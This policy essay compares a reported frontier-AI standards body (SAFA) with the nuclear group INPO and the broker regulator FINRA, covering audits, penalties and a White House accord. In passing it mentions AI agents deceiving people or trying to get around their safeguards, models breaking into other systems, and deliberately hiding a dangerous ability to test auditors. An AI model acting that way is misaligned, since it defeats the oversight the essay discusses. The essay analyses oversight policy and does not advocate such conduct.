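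INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so most of the pressure on operators is financial and legal. Federal rules require operators to carry about $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, if they can get it on reasonable terms. Most buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own. The insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. Under a separate law, if an accident at any plant causes very large damage to the public, all operators help pay, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. An accident at a careless competitor's plant can therefore cost them a great deal of money even if customers don't panic.

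### What INPO depends on

American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they were capable of in 1980, and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Serious safety events also became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, tightened its rules in the same period, and utilities make more money from plants that don't break down.

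The best evidence on INPO's limits comes from Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised it for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered a shutdown. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO understood the problem better than most outsiders, but its advice had far more effect after the NRC closed the plant.

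Even together, INPO and the NRC can miss a serious hazard. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years in which both organisations were inspecting the plant.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will talk frankly. The NRC can read them, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep INPO reports from the public if INPO had supplied them voluntarily. People who live near a plant therefore can't learn its rating. Keeping it from them to get honest reports seems reasonable only because residents also have a public regulator that publishes its own inspection findings.

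The utilities also had the advantage of hardly competing with each other. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an engineer visiting another company's plant learned nothing that would help take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. Labs could borrow INPO's follow-up visits, but they would probably need independent inspectors instead of each other's staff.

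### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's Hassabis asked the United States to create a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA. The body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored above them would count as a frontier lab. Those labs would let the body review a new model for up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the US.

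The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, including tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Other tests would look for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. The AI labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own held-back tests and update them perhaps every three months. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the AI labs if the danger became serious enough.

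Demis Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and he wanted most of its board members to be independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a stricter regulator, a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

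An executive order from June left companies free to withhold information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Officials later circulated a draft order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for the developers of the most advanced models, two people who had seen a draft told The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft order never won enough support inside the administration.

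The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had begun their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, and the first report about SAFA followed on 24 September.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave more details, drawing on The Information and later coverage. Much of what the public knows about SAFA still comes from unnamed sources.

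| Part of the plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI confirmed this publicly, as The Straits Times reported |
| The labs will launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | The Information reported this from people familiar with the matter |
| Its name will be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Reported as tentative |
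| It will set standards for testing models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors | Later press reports, which Stan summarised |
| The labs have considered several well-known people as chief executive | Reported, with no confirmed choice |
| Other members, penalties, and whether it will test models itself | No published decision |

As reported, SAFA would do less than the organisation Hassabis proposed, which would test models and could eventually keep them off the market. SAFA would instead write testing standards and certify others to apply them. This would require far fewer staff and less computing power, and SAFA would not have to hold the most dangerous test questions. But if it never examined a model itself, it would depend heavily on auditors the labs had hired.

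### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, the labs made a separate set of promises to the president. Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, didn't sign.

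*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have. Internal controls monitor a model during training and use, and should stop it from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which overlaps with what SAFA would do.

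The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

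A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), an article about recommendations by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that Clayton may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission to set one up would fall far short of the SEC's powers over FINRA, and it isn't clear that the administration has adopted the idea.

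The accord had no dates until December, when the task force met the companies and the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them, with SpaceX in the place of xAI:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
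- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of independent directors to review compliance.

The companies have promised only to begin work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, because the commitments don't set a date for finishing the audit. They also don't include a common standard for it. One auditor might try to break a model's safeguards and another might read a company's policies and interview its staff, yet both companies could truthfully say they had passed an external audit. Each company also sets its own minimum standards for its controls.

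The deadlines are still useful. If a company has no auditor by January, journalists and legislators can point out that it missed the deadline, which they couldn't do under an accord without dates. Breaking a public promise can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has punished many companies for deceiving consumers by breaking their own privacy promises, and it could try the same argument against a lab that advertised an audit that never took place. A lab that quietly reduced the scope of its audit would probably avoid such a case. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force.

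### Who certifies the auditors

The accord requires auditors, and SAFA would reportedly certify auditors, so the accord could rely on SAFA's certification. A certificate would need to show that an auditor has the skill to find problems, the independence to report them, and the security to protect a lab's secrets.

An auditor's skill is the easiest quality to check. A certifier could take an old model, secretly train it to hide a dangerous ability, and see whether the applicant found the ability. It could also inspect the computers the applicant uses for testing. An inspection of Irregular's test machines before the 2026 break-ins might have protected Anthropic, Meta and Google. But certification could make this kind of failure worse if the requirements were so expensive to meet that every lab ended up with the same two or three auditors.

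Independence is harder to achieve, as the accounting profession found. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The profession regulated itself at the time, partly by having big firms review each other. Deloitte had just completed a favourable review of Andersen when Enron collapsed in December 2001. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

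SAFA would start from a weaker position than the accountants did in 2001. Accountants were judging other accountants, whereas at SAFA the companies under audit would control the organisation that decides who may audit them. An auditor that embarrassed Google could lose a client and might also fear losing its certificate. SAFA could reduce this problem by having auditors certified by a panel that no lab appoints or can dismiss, limiting how much of an auditor's income may come from one lab, and requiring labs to change auditors every few years. It could also choose each lab's auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that labs could not shop around for a lenient one.

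The nuclear industry offers a better precedent for industry certification. From 1985, instead of issuing detailed rules, the NRC let INPO accredit training programmes for plant workers. A court decided in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, so the NRC issued some in 1993. It still accepts INPO accreditation as one way to comply. The law imposes the duty, the industry body does the detailed checking, and the regulator can step in if the checking becomes too lenient. A future law could likewise accept a SAFA certificate as one way to comply. Until then, labs would have to use certified auditors only because they had promised to.

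### SAFA compared with FINRA and INPO

| Feature | FINRA | INPO | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies join | Federal law requires it | Their insurer requires it, and every operator belongs | Three companies chose to. Nothing compels others |
| Rules | Its own, with SEC approval | Its own, above the NRC's minimum | Its own, with no outside approval |
| Inspection | Its examiners visit at least every four years | Teams with staff from other plants visit about every two years | Perhaps only through certified auditors |
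| Incidents | Firms report certain violations within 30 days | Plants report events, and INPO sends lessons to all of them | Reporting rules planned, with no published deadlines or recipients |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and loss of membership | None announced |
| Board | More public than industry members | Mostly executives of member companies | Unknown. Hassabis suggested an independent majority |
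| Public information | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records | Very little about individual plants | Unknown |
| Regulator behind it | SEC | NRC | None planned |

The labs have described FINRA as their model, but SAFA lacks the two features that make FINRA work, which are compulsory membership and oversight by a government agency. INPO is a more realistic comparison because it has no legal power of its own, but its members depend on a shared insurer and face a regulator that can close their plants.

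The US government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks before it could release them. Axios reported that OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. The threat of another order might push labs to cooperate with SAFA, much as the NRC's power to close plants helped INPO. But the NRC acts under published rules, so a utility knows roughly what will get its plant closed. Labs had no such rules in June, so they could conclude that good relations with the White House would protect them better than good test results.

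SAFA could also create penalties by contract. Each member might deposit money that it would lose if it released a model that had failed. These deposits would have to be very large. If releasing a model three weeks early were worth $1 billion to a lab, and the lab expected SAFA to catch it half the time, only a penalty above $2 billion would make cheating unprofitable. That is far more than FINRA's record fine of $57 million.

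Penalties also increase the antitrust risk of any agreement to withhold a product. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange because it had ordered its members to disconnect their telephone lines to an outside broker and refused to tell him why. SAFA would need to give reasons, hear the other side and allow an appeal, even when the evidence was a secret question about biological weapons.

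Penalties would also discourage frank incident reports, which INPO gets partly because it can't fine anyone. If SAFA does gain the power to impose penalties, a separate organisation should collect incident reports, as NASA does for US aviation.

### The case against SAFA

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs rules. His objection in September was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported. Three companies that lead the market would decide what safe development requires, and they might in good faith choose requirements that suit how they already work.

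Smaller companies have some reason to worry about cost. The number of brokerage firms under FINRA fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Small firms often blame the burden of compliance, though mergers and falling commissions also played a part. Hassabis tried to address this concern by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help, but it depends on benchmarks that the body would keep updating. If the threshold rises as models improve, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may become exempt because newer ones are better. If the threshold stays where it is, start-ups will soon reach it. A threshold based on specific dangerous abilities would keep the weapon-capable model covered, but start-ups would still soon reach it.

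Open-weight developers would have a harder time, because they can't respond to a bad result by adding a filter on their own servers, as Google can. A strict test of the model without safeguards might therefore block an open release and allow a closed one with the same abilities. The difference has a good safety reason, but the three founders sell mainly closed models and would profit from it. Hassabis proposed that the board include people from the open-source world, but it is unclear from the reports about SAFA whether the board will.

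A SAFA certificate could also become compulsory without any law requiring it. If large customers or government departments refused to buy models that SAFA's auditors hadn't approved, other developers would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Antitrust law offers them some protection, and open membership would offer more.

Other critics object more to the absence of public authority than to who is in charge. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the labs' plan to police themselves, according to Stan. These critics have the stronger argument, because a broker suspended by FINRA can't escape the suspension by resigning, but a lab that failed a SAFA test could leave immediately and release its model. SAFA would also have no power over xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer that never joined.

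A weak body might even delay a stronger one. Sacks's reaction to the accord shows how easily officials can treat a voluntary promise as a solution. If SAFA announced its first standards while Congress was considering a law, the labs' lobbyists could argue that the law was no longer necessary.

### The case for starting without the government

The labs can answer that they asked for supervision and didn't get it. Hassabis proposed federal oversight, Amodei wanted an agency that could block releases, and Stan reports that the labs planned a private body only after the draft executive order stalled. This history makes it harder to believe that SAFA began as a plan to avoid regulation. But it doesn't show that the labs would accept whatever law Congress wrote, since a company can safely support strict rules that it expects never to pass.

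Speed is a better argument for a private body. FINRA may wait up to 240 days for the SEC to decide on one rule, and METR's measure of what AI models can do doubles more than twice in that time. A private body could replace its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggested, without waiting for a regulator's approval. This would still be risky if the labs approved each change, so SAFA would do better to give its technical staff that authority and publish the general reasons for their decisions.

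The labs also have much of the expertise. Their engineers know how to get the best performance out of a model and which safeguards fail, and CAISI would struggle to match them on its present budget. Leaving that knowledge unused until Congress agrees on a regulator would be foolish. But the body can hire or consult some of those engineers without letting their employers run it. FINRA employs many former brokers, while most of its board is from outside the industry.

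Whether SAFA is worth having depends partly on what it would replace. It is clearly worse than a law with a competent regulator, but a shared audit standard, even without penalties, would be an improvement over six companies each hiring an auditor on its own terms. Members could begin with testing standards and auditor certification, which need less compulsion than a ban on releasing a model that fails testing, and publish the names of labs that refused to take part.

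FINRA's history gives some support to starting with a voluntary body. Congress authorised associations like NASD, FINRA's predecessor, in 1938, and membership wasn't compulsory for all over-the-counter brokers until 1983. But the SEC supervised NASD from the beginning, and members could give each other discounts they had to deny outsiders, so few brokers could afford to stay out. SAFA would start without a supervisor or a comparable incentive to join. The labs could partly fill this gap by writing into SAFA's charter that whichever regulator Congress creates will have access to its standards, audit reports and voting records.
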